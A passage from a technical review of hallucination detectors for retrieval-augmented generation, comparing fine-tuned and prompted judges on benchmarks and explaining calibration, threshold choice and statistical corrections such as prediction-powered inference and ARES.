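GPT-4-turbo and Llama 2 are out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit from the Russian bank Sber's AI laboratory, tests newer models on RAGTruth and reports F1 for each task but not overall. The table includes LettuceDetect and RAG-HAT for comparison.

| Judge | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries |
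|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 91.0 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 60.0 | 86.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 43.9 | 75.1 | 41.1 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned with LoRA | 48.9 | 82.6 | 27.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned with LoRA | 51.4 | 78.3 | 14.0 |
| RAG-HAT (2024) | 74.8 | 91.6 | 67.6 |
| LettuceDetect-large (2025) | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 |

The fine-tuned Qwen model has the best score on summaries, but RAG-HAT is still ahead of it on the other two tasks, and both average 78.0% across the three. The main gain since 2024 is that a model half the size of RAG-HAT can now match its average. Prompted models have improved more. GPT-5.4-mini scores 8 to 14 points higher than GPT-4-turbo did, though it had some help from human labels because Parchiev and colleagues chose its threshold on RAGTruth's training answers. It still scores lower than LettuceDetect on all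 three tasks, and LettuceDetect is far cheaper to run.

The low encoder scores in this test are weak evidence about encoders in general. LettuceDetect uses the same ModernBERT-large and scores 21 points higher on questions and 32 points higher on summaries. The difference must come from the training, perhaps because LoRA changes only a small set of added parameters. DeBERTa's 78.3% on data-to-text is exactly the score it would get by flagging everything, and its AUROC there is 49.0%, slightly worse than chance.

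GPT-5.4-mini is a small model. *TPA* (2025) tested a larger one, Claude Opus 4.6, against RAGTruth's human labels as a judge for labelling new answers. On 450 answers written by Llama-2-7B, Claude had an accuracy of 82%, an F1 of 83% and a kappa of 0.64. This F1 can't be compared with the 79.2% or 83.9% for the whole test set, because Llama-2-7B hallucinated often. The accuracy and F1 together imply that roughly half of these answers contain a hallucination, compared with 35% of the full set. Flagging all 450 would give an F1 of about 67%.

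Kappa is more useful here. Claude's kappa of 0.64 is well below the 0.83 estimated for two of RAGTruth's annotators. In some of the disagreements, Claude may have caught real errors that the annotators overlooked, so the gap doesn't show how often Claude was wrong.

In one comparison, the much smaller FaithLens did about as well as GPT-5.2. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 among its judges, but tested factual correctness, not groundedness. It found that no automatic method agreed with a person as well as a second person did (kappa 0.81).

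### When the answer key comes from the teacher

Much of the case that small judges beat LLMs comes from RAGBench. Friel and colleagues compared their fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder with GPT-3.5 on all 12 of its datasets. The encoder was better at detecting hallucinated responses on every dataset, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.65 for GPT-3.5. The margin was often wide, such as 0.80 against 0.51 on questions about medical abstracts.

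This comparison shows that an encoder can beat GPT-3.5, but not that it can beat LLMs in general. GPT-3.5 was a weak judge even in 2024, and it had written many of the answers it was judging. It was also prompted for a verdict instead of a graded score, which usually lowers AUROC because many pairs of answers tie.

The other limitation is that GPT-4 labeled both the encoder's training data and its test data. The encoder would therefore gain points for copying GPT-4's mistakes, and GPT-3.5 would lose points for avoiding them. The encoder lost to another method on only one dataset, DelucionQA, which contains questions about a car manual. Ragas scored 0.70 on it and the encoder scored 0.64. Some of the other scores depend on very few cases. For example, about 1% of the 508 test answers in the contracts dataset are hallucinated, so the encoder's 0.80 there depends on about five answers.

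The TRIVIA+ results of Chen and colleagues show how much a test labelled by a language model can favour a judge. The table compares detectors' scores on the human labels with their scores on the language model's labels. The latter apparently came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also powers three of the detectors.

| Detector | F1, model's labels | F1, human labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with three examples | 0.929 | 0.692 | 0.237 |
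| Claude with an optimised prompt | 0.912 | 0.670 | 0.242 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.763 | 0.675 | 0.088 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.708 | 0.663 | 0.045 |

SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the question several more times and measures how far those answers contradict the original. The four detectors are within three points of each other on human labels, but on the model's labels the two Claude judges are more than 20 points ahead of the fine-tuned Mistral because they resemble the model that did the labelling. RAGBench may favour its encoder in the same way, by an unknown amount.

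Training a judge on a language model's labels does much less harm than testing it on them. Chen and colleagues tested Mistral on human labels, and its F1 was 0.663 when it was trained on human labels and 0.643 when it was trained on the language model's labels.

### Luna-2 and the score of a constant answer

Goel and colleagues report that Luna-2 nearly matches GPT-4.1, scoring an F1 of 0.95 on groundedness to GPT-4.1's 0.96. They tested both on about 5,000 answers from RAGBench, roughly 4,400 of them grounded. Both scores measure agreement with labels from GPT-4 rather than from human annotators.

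The class balance is a bigger problem. The published precision and recall only fit the class sizes if grounded answers are the positive class. A judge that always answered "true" would then have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 4,400 / 5,000 = 0.88. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.88 × 1.00 / (0.88 + 1.00) = 0.94

This judge would never detect a hallucination, but it would be only 0.01 behind Luna-2 and 0.02 behind GPT-4.1.

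To find out how many hallucinations Luna-2 catches, one can work backwards from its precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.96 with Llama 3.2 3B as the base model:

1. It passes 0.96 × 4,400 = 4,224 grounded answers and wrongly flags the other 176.
2. Since 93% of the answers it passes are grounded, it passes 4,224 / 0.93 = 4,542 in total.
3. The passes therefore include 318 hallucinated answers, which leaves 282 of the 600 that it catches.
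4. It raises 282 + 176 = 458 flags, of which 62% are right.

Its F1 is 0.53 with hallucinated answers as the positive class. The table shows the same calculation for some of the other base models Goel and colleagues tried.

| Base model | Precision | Recall | F1, grounded positive | Hallucinated answers caught | F1, hallucinated positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "true") | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0% | 0 |
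| Ministral-3B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | At most about 5% | Below 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | About 47% | About 0.53 |
| Qwen-8B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | About 63% | About 0.68 |

Three of the seven base models thus behave almost exactly like a judge that always answers "true". Even allowing for rounding in the published figures, they caught at most about one in twenty hallucinated answers. Goel and colleagues conclude that performance is similar across base models. The F1 scores are similar, but an increase from 0.95 to 0.96 can mean catching 63% of hallucinated answers instead of 47%. Goel and colleagues don't report GPT-4.1's precision and recall, so its lead over Luna-2 could be trivial or substantial.

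### Large prompted judges against small detectors

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* has the broadest comparison on human labels. It covers four sets of summaries: AggreFact-SOTA (written by pre-ChatGPT models), RAGTruth's summaries, TofuEval's meeting summaries, and FaithBench. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy in percent (chance is 50) when it judged a whole summary at once. Both prompted models used the same prompt.

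| Detector | Parameters | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 355 million | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| o3-mini, prompted | Not published | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
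| GPT-4o, prompted | Not published | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

The small detectors do fairly well on older summaries but much worse on summaries by newer models, whose errors tend to be subtler. On average, GPT-4o scores almost 12 points higher than HHEM but only four points higher than the larger, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which a company can run on its own hardware. Splitting summaries into claims helps the smallest detectors, raising HHEM to 67.1% and the smaller MiniCheck to 68.8%, but lowers the larger MiniCheck to 71.2%.

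A small fine-tuned detector can beat a larger prompted model. HHEM is about seven points better than Llama-3.1 8B when both judge whole summaries, even though Llama has more than 70 times as many parameters. When they judge claims separately, the two are less than a point apart.

FaithBench selected its articles based on disagreements among detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, which probably lowered the scores of those two. FaithJudge scored 84.0% on the same summaries, far above the best results for HHEM (66.7%) and either version of MiniCheck (61.6%), but it was given annotated summaries of the same articles. The method also helps weaker judges, with GPT-4o reaching 79.5% and Llama-3.3 70B reaching 77.5%, so good annotated examples can matter more than the choice of LLM.

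FaithJudge, the more accurate judge, also ranked language models more reliably. Its ranking of ten models put six of the 45 possible pairs in the wrong order, compared with a ranking based on FaithBench's human labels that counted every type of hallucination. Vectara's HHEM leaderboard, which uses a different set of articles, had 16 pairs in the wrong order, and a random ranking would have about half.

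These results also cast doubt on the low ranking of prompted LLMs on RAGTruth. LettuceDetect's published precision and recall on RAGTruth's summaries imply a balanced accuracy of 73.3%, almost 12 points below GPT-4o's 85.1%, even though LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth and GPT-4o was given no examples. The two tests may not have used the same summaries, but the gap is large. GPT-4-turbo did poorly in 2024 mainly because of false alarms. Only 35% of the answers contained a hallucination, but it flagged about 73%.

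### Where fine-tuning on similar answers wins

A fine-tuned judge is most likely to outperform the alternatives on answers like those it was trained on. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately for each dataset and compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet under three prompts. The first prompt had no examples, the second had three examples that the judge had previously got wrong, and the third was the second rewritten by Anthropic's prompt optimiser. The table gives F1 for hallucinated answers.

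| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no examples | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Claude, three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 |
| Claude, optimised prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.670 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |

The fine-tuned model is almost perfect on HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. A model can learn to recognise the style of such planted errors without getting better at checking facts. On naturally occurring errors, the fine-tuned model scores four points higher than Claude on RAGTruth and three points lower on TRIVIA+. This comparison slightly favours the fine-tuned model because Chen and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise F1, which they couldn't do with Claude's yes-or-no verdicts.

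Claude also gained little from its extra instructions. The three examples changed its F1 by about one point at most. The optimised prompt raised recall on RAGTruth from 0.86 to 0.96 but cut precision from 0.48 to 0.37. Developers therefore need to check a rewritten prompt against human labels before using it, even if it looks more thorough.

*RAGognizer* (2026) tested fixed detectors, including an ordinary DeBERTa entailment model, on four question-answering datasets. The table gives AUROC in percent, and the last column averages the three datasets other than RAGTruth.

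| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench | Average without RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa entailment model | 53.3 | 68.2 | 78.3 | 62.6 | 69.7 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 71.7 | 61.5 | 77.0 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 91.9 | 65.8 | 77.0 | 60.9 | 67.9 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 63.1 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 71.7 | 78.9 |

LettuceDetect, whose training data included RAGTruth, scores almost 39 points higher than the entailment model on that dataset but slightly lower on average across the other three. HHEM-2.1-Open was also trained on RAGTruth and shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. MiniCheck does poorly on RAGTruth but is the best of the four models on every other dataset, perhaps because its training examples came from many kinds of document. RAGTruth scores alone are therefore a poor guide to which judge a company should use for its own documents.

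A judge can also learn to overlook what its annotators tended to miss. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on RAGTruth-Enhance, their relabelled version of RAGTruth's test set, and on the smaller RAGTruth++. In their own method, GPT-4o mini splits an answer into claims, checks each claim against overlapping parts of the context, and then checks it against the whole context. The HHEM they tested is Vectara's commercial version. The table gives scores on RAGTruth-Enhance, except for the last column, which gives F1 on RAGTruth++.

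| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on RAGTruth++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, claim by claim | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 | 0.776 |
| HHEM | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 | 0.424 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 | 0.371 |

LettuceDetect's large version had a precision of 80% and a recall of 78% with the original labels. With the revised labels, LettuceDetect has a precision of 91% and a recall of 55%. Some of its apparent false alarms were therefore real errors, but it misses many of the errors the first annotators missed. About 62% of answers in the revised set contain a hallucination, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.77, higher than that of either HHEM or LettuceDetect.

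The prompted model's lead calls for some caution, because a language model helped choose which labels to revise and the researchers behind the revision also built the winning method. However, a separate company produced RAGTruth++, and on that dataset even a single GPT-4o mini prompt that did not split the answer into claims scored 0.727. Fine-tuned judges therefore score higher under the labelling standard they were trained on, but a prompted judge can beat them when the standard is stricter.

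### Where prompted judges hold up better

The large prompted judge has an advantage on long contexts. When Chen and colleagues divided TRIVIA+ by context length, the fine-tuned Mistral was slightly ahead on contexts under 1,000 characters, with an F1 of 0.725 against 0.712 for Claude prompted without examples. On contexts over 5,000 characters, Mistral's F1 dropped to 0.504 and Claude's to 0.621. The optimised prompt lost most of this advantage, scoring 0.535 on the long contexts.

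General models also seem to do better on questions that require calculation. Sardana compared five methods on six datasets covering finance, medicine, simple explanations and reading comprehension. Three of the methods were HHEM 2.1, the 70-billion-parameter version of Lynx, and Prometheus 2, an LLM fine-tuned to rate answers from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. The other two used GPT-4o mini, one as a plain judge with a 5-point scale and the other inside Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). TLM combines the model's assessment of an answer with its token probabilities and with how consistently it answers the same question again.

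TLM was among the best methods by AUROC on all six datasets. The plain judge was among the best on four and Prometheus on three, while HHEM and Lynx were among the best on none. The general model's advantage was clearest on DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a Wikipedia passage. TLM came first there and the plain judge second, and Sardana found none of the other methods very useful. Prometheus did best where answers were in prose, on explanations for beginners and on medical abstracts.

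Several features of the test favoured the general methods. Its labels record whether an answer was correct, which is what the plain judge is prompted to assess, while HHEM checks only whether the context supports the answer. Sardana reported Lynx's results on only two datasets, leaving out the four it had been trained on. The study's code is in Cleanlab's repository, so a group with no connection to the company needs to confirm TLM's first place.

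## Are the scores calibrated, and can they estimate how often a system hallucinates?

An operator can't determine from benchmark accuracy how to read a single score, or what share of a live system's answers contain a hallucination. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that an answer is grounded only if the judge is calibrated. For a calibrated judge, the share of grounded answers at each score equals that score, so 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are grounded.

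One answer can't show whether a judge is calibrated. In an example from Sardana, HHEM scores the response "I am in California" at 0.3 when the context is "I am in the United States". To check whether 0.3 is the right probability, someone would have to collect a few hundred answers with scores near 0.3 and count how many are grounded.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such counts. It sorts the answers into bins by score and measures the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of grounded answers. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The following table shows made-up results for 100 answers.

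| Score | Answers | Grounded | Share grounded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.11, so the scores are off by 11 percentage points on average. This figure is rough because there are so few answers. In a bin of 20, chance can easily move the observed share by 0.1.

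The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a grounded answer and 0 for a hallucinated one. Each grounded answer with a score of 0.9 adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and each hallucinated answer with that score adds 0.81. The average over all 100 answers is 0.201. Lower values are better for both measures.

Now suppose the judge scored the same three groups 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, or gave every answer 0.56, the overall share of grounded answers.

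| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.201 |
| 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.184 |
| 0.56 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.246 |

The top two rows have the same AUROC, but only one is calibrated. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling answers apart. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate answers, but it doesn't show which fault a judge has.

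### Normalising two logits doesn't calibrate them

Goel and colleagues list "probability normalization for calibrated scores" among the contributions of Luna-2. The system compares the logits for "true" and "false" and converts them into two numbers that sum to one. Any pair of logits can be normalised this way, whether or not the resulting scores are calibrated. For example, logits of 2.0 and 0.5 give a score of 0.82. If a model doubled all its logits, the same answer would score 0.95, and if it halved them, 0.68. In all three versions, the two numbers sum to one and the answers rank in the same order, but at most one version can match the observed frequencies.

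Training with cross-entropy pushes the scores towards the true share of grounded answers, so a well-trained model may be roughly calibrated on answers like those in its training data. But a model that has memorised its training examples can keep lowering the loss by making its logits more extreme, which makes it overconfident on new answers. Goel and colleagues claim that Luna-2 is calibrated, but the claim is untested because they published ROC curves and no ECE or Brier score.

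### What researchers have measured

Calibration figures are harder to find than accuracy figures. Vectara presents HHEM's scores as probabilities, but Sardana tested HHEM only by AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. For LettuceDetect, Kovács and Recski report precision, recall and F1, which don't measure whether its token probabilities are accurate.

Jev is a judge model trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.066 to 0.116 on LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits, two benchmarks for checking claims and summaries against documents. An error of 7 to 12 percentage points is tolerable for deciding which answers to review first, but large for a decision that depends on the difference between 90% and 99%.

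In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) tested token probabilities instead of a judge's verdicts. Their main score, perplexity, is low when a language model assigns high probability to each token of the answer, given the context and question. They compared short faithful answers with answers of similar length that contained a planted error. When converted to probabilities, perplexity had an ECE of 0.072 and a Brier score of 0.187. Adding two other token-probability measures and the embedding distance between answer and context improved these to 0.035 and 0.150. If the two classes were about equal in size, always predicting 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25.

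Those figures cover only the planted errors. On 875 human-labelled RAGTruth answers to questions, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.58 and the combination 0.64. In some tests where the system retrieved a single passage, unsupported answers tended to get lower perplexity than supported ones. For one model, the AUROC was 0.20, and 93 of the 100 answers were unsupported. When the context contains little evidence, the model can answer fluently from memory, so an unsupported answer gets a low perplexity. Retrieving a second passage raised the AUROC to 0.76. A conversion from perplexity to probability that was fitted when retrieval worked well would be badly wrong when retrieval fails.

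*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found much worse calibration on 600 answers from small language models, not all of them in RAG settings. The ECE was 0.368 for an entailment model and 0.372 for a method that resamples the answer and measures agreement. Semantic entropy, which measures how much resampled answers differ in meaning, had the best ECE (0.083), but only after Cherif corrected its scores, which had been higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones. A method in which the model evaluates its own answer had the best AUROC (0.688).

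None of these tests measures the calibration of repeated verdicts such as ChainPoll's, which can all share one mistake. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in entropy, which stays low when a model repeats one wrong output with high certainty. Checking the calibration of either repeated verdicts or a judge's stated numerical confidence requires comparing the values with human labels.

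### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

With human labels, a developer can recalibrate a judge without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the difference between the two logits by a constant T, which the developer chooses to minimise cross-entropy on labelled answers not used in training. A T above 1 corrects overconfidence by moving every score towards 0.5. For example, with T = 2, a score of 0.82 becomes 0.68.

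Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it needs relatively few labels, but it can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. It therefore can't correct a judge that is systematically too lenient, such as one whose score of 0.5 corresponds to a 31% chance that the text is consistent with its source. Platt scaling, which Ansari and Agrahari used, adds a second parameter that shifts all the scores up or down.

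Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability that the answer is grounded. Suppose answers with scores near 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are grounded 20%, 45%, 40% and 85% of the time, with equal numbers in each group. The two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both 42.5%. This flexibility requires more labels, because with few of them the fitted probabilities follow chance variation. Any of these methods can fail if the labelled answers differ from the ones the judge will score later.

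### Choosing a threshold

Calibrated scores let an operator derive the threshold from costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is hallucinated, a the cost of a needless review and m the cost of a missed hallucination. Flagging the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and passing it has an expected cost of pm. Flagging is cheaper when

p > a / (a + m)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless review, the operator should flag every answer with a hallucination probability above 0.1. The common default threshold of 0.5 is right only when both mistakes are equally bad. The default can also produce poor classifications from a model that ranks answers well. On a multi-turn version of RAGTruth, Jev had an AUROC of 0.976 but an F1 of only 0.522 at a threshold of 0.5, because the set had just 12 positive cases.

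The limit is often how many answers people can check. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) notes that the threshold in a live system has to be set to suit this review capacity.

If scores aren't calibrated, a developer can still choose a threshold using labelled answers. Choosing it on the test answers would inflate F1, because the threshold would fit their chance variation. Published comparisons that give each method its best threshold, as Kulkarni and colleagues' did, may therefore overstate what a user would get. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) instead chooses the threshold with the best F1 on RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers and applies it unchanged to the 2,700 test answers. That threshold still suits RAGTruth's mix of answers, which may differ from a company's own.

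*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses conformal calibration, which sets the threshold so that the judge catches a chosen share of hallucinations. For a target of 90%, a developer with 99 labelled hallucinations sorts them by suspicion score and uses the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. A new hallucination of the same kind then has a 90% chance of scoring at or above the threshold. The method doesn't limit false alarms. A judge that gave random scores would also meet the target, by flagging about 90% of all answers.

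### When hallucinations are rare

About 943 of the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test set (35%) contain a hallucination. LettuceDetect's large version detects these answers with a precision of 80.4% and a recall of 78.1%. It therefore catches 736 of them and flags 736 / 0.804 = 915 answers in total. The other 179 flags are false alarms, which gives a false-alarm rate of 10.2% among the 1,757 grounded answers.

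A live system may hallucinate much less often. Suppose 5% of its 10,000 answers contain a hallucination, and LettuceDetect keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate. LettuceDetect would catch 390 of the 500 hallucinated answers but also flag 969 of the 9,500 grounded ones, so only 29% of the answers it flags would contain a hallucination. The table repeats the calculation for other hallucination rates.

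| Answers hallucinated | Answers flagged | Flags that are right | Passed answers that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 33.9% | 80% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 23.8% | 66% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 29% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 7% | 0.2% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but its precision falls as hallucinations become rarer. Thresholds chosen for high precision have the same problem. Ansari and Agrahari found thresholds with a precision of at least 95% for every model and dataset in their controlled test. If half the answers in such a test are hallucinated, a precision of 95% means 19 correct flags for each false alarm. If only 5% are hallucinated, there are 19 grounded answers for each hallucinated one, and the same threshold's precision drops to 50%.

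Calibration depends on the hallucination rate too. Suppose a judge is calibrated on data where 35% of answers are hallucinated, and it gives an answer a hallucination probability of 0.5, which is even odds. On a system where the rate is 5%, correcting for the lower rate multiplies the odds by (5/95) / (35/65), or about 0.1, and the probability falls to 9%. This assumes that hallucinated and grounded answers each have the same distribution of scores on both systems.

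### Correcting the flag rate

In the example above, a dashboard would show that the judge flagged 13.6% of answers, more than twice the true rate of 5%. An operator who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true rate. Let π be the share of answers that are hallucinated, r the recall, f the false-alarm rate and q the share that the judge flags. The flags consist of caught hallucinations and false alarms:

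q = rπ + f(1 − π) = f + (r − f)π

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

For LettuceDetect, the formula gives (0.136 − 0.102) / (0.78 − 0.102) = 0.05. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that the judge must do better than guessing, meaning r is greater than f.

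The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates it uses, which can vary between kinds of answer. LettuceDetect's published results imply different rates for each of RAGTruth's three tasks. The table shows the effect of applying the overall rates to a system that performs only one task and hallucinates in 5% of answers.

| Task | Recall | False-alarm rate | Answers flagged | Corrected estimate (true rate 5%) |
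|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 75% | 8% | 11.7% | 2.2% |
| Data-to-text | 87% | 17% | 20.0% | 14.5% |
| Summaries | 56% | 9% | 11.5% | 2.0% |

The estimates differ by a factor of seven, although the true rate is the same. An operator who used them to compare a summariser with a data-to-text system would wrongly conclude that the summariser is far more reliable.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of error when judges marked exam answers from two language models. On biology questions, one judge's r − f was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, one comparison favoured the weaker model with high confidence. Because the formula divides by r − f, a small difference also magnifies any error in f. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring r − f separately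 for each system before trusting a correction.

A very low flag rate can be just as misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that evaluated customer-transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. If 5% of answers are bad, a judge with a recall of 0.2 and no false alarms would flag 1% of all answers, and would have a 37% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100.

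### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average without estimating recall or the false-alarm rate. People label a random sample of the system's answers, and the judge scores both the sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 13.6% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 200, it flags 27 (13.5%) and people find hallucinations in 10 (5%). The judge's rate is 8.5 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 13.6 − 8.5 = 5.1%.

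The labelled sample has to come from the system under test. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if hallucinations are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the large set. The flag-rate correction stays unbiased then, as long as recall and the false-alarm rate don't change. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is more precise than the flag-rate correction when the two sets match. They also cover PPI++, a variant that starts with the human rate on the sample and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's rates on the large set and the sample. It is the same as ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and ignores the judge when λ = 0.

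The variance formulas in these two papers show how much a judge helps. The table applies them to LettuceDetect's error rates, with 10,000 scored answers and 200 random human labels, and gives approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Method | 5% hallucinated | 35% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 | ±6.6 |
| Flag-rate correction | ±6.4 | ±7.2 |
| PPI | ±4.4 | ±5.3 |
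| PPI++ with the best λ | ±2.7 | ±4.9 |

At a hallucination rate of 5%, the flag-rate correction and ordinary PPI both give worse estimates than the 200 labels alone. The judge raises so many false alarms that the uncertainty about them outweighs the benefit of 10,000 extra answers. PPI++ gains a little because it gives the judge a small weight. The judge is more useful when hallucinations are common.

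Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the flag-rate correction to beat human labels alone. If 5% of answers contain hallucinations, their formula requires the judge to classify about 96% of hallucinated answers and about 96% of grounded answers correctly. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, whatever the true rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

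von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, obtained a similar result with a Bayesian model of RAG systems. They started with 200 answers that had human labels and added 5,000 that GPT-4o-mini had judged. The 95% interval for how often the model behaved appropriately, answering correctly or declining when retrieval had failed, narrowed only from 9.4 to 8.0 points. The judge had accepted 43% of the wrong answers. It assessed retrieval and correctness instead of groundedness, but the arithmetic is the same.

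### ARES

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, combined PPI with judges that they trained for each collection of documents. A user supplies the documents, at least five example questions and answers, and about 150 or more human-labelled examples. The groundedness score then takes four steps:

1. FLAN-T5 XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, writes questions and answers from passages in the collection. ARES drops any question for which the retriever doesn't return the original passage first.
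2. The generated answers serve as grounded examples. For hallucinated ones, ARES takes answers from other passages and has FLAN-T5 write answers that contradict the passage, in equal numbers.
3. A DeBERTa-v3-large encoder learns to tell the two kinds apart. Training stops when its loss on the human-labelled examples hasn't improved for three rounds.
4. The judge labels a sample of the RAG system's answers, and PPI uses the human labels to correct the average and give a 95% confidence interval.

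Two other judges score context relevance and answer relevance in the same way. Systems are ranked by the midpoints of their intervals.

The training examples for groundedness include few plausible but unsupported additions, such as "worldwide" added to a claim about free postage. Answers taken from other passages are usually off topic, and contradictions are usually obvious. The human labels are also used both to decide when training stops and to correct the result. PPI assumes that the judge is independent of those labels, so this reuse could bias the estimate slightly.

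Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested groundedness only on two datasets with human attribution labels, using 200 labels for each correction. The last two rows of the table aren't in the paper but follow from its figures.

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Answers evaluated | 707 | 510 |
| Grounded, according to people | 45.8% | 85.9% |
| Grounded, according to ARES | 47.8% | 83.5% |
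| Accuracy of the judge | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy of giving every answer the more common verdict | 54.2% | 85.9% |
| Margin from 200 human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±4.8 points |

The estimates are within 2.5 points of the true values, but the judge contributed little to that accuracy. On CNN/Daily Mail, the judge was less accurate than a rule that passes every answer. The 200 human labels alone would often have produced estimates as close. Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that ARES can reliably distinguish faithful answers from hallucinated ones, but an accuracy of 62.5% doesn't support that conclusion for individual answers.

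The evidence on relevance is stronger. The ARES paper tests the method on nine mock systems for each of six datasets, with success rates from 70% to 90%, and ARES ranked them better than Ragas did on average. It also did better than labelling 150 answers from each system by hand, using 300 labels in total instead of 1,350. But ARES needs fewer labels because it uses one labelled set for systems with different success rates, and Lee and colleagues show that PPI can be biased in that situation. ARES also transferred poorly to bigger changes, such as from English to other languages or from text to code.

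### Predicting which judge to trust

All these corrections treat a judge's error rates as fixed for a whole set of answers. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the bank Wells Fargo instead predict how reliable each judge will be on each answer. Their method, LLM Jury-on-Demand, uses a pool of ten language models as judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

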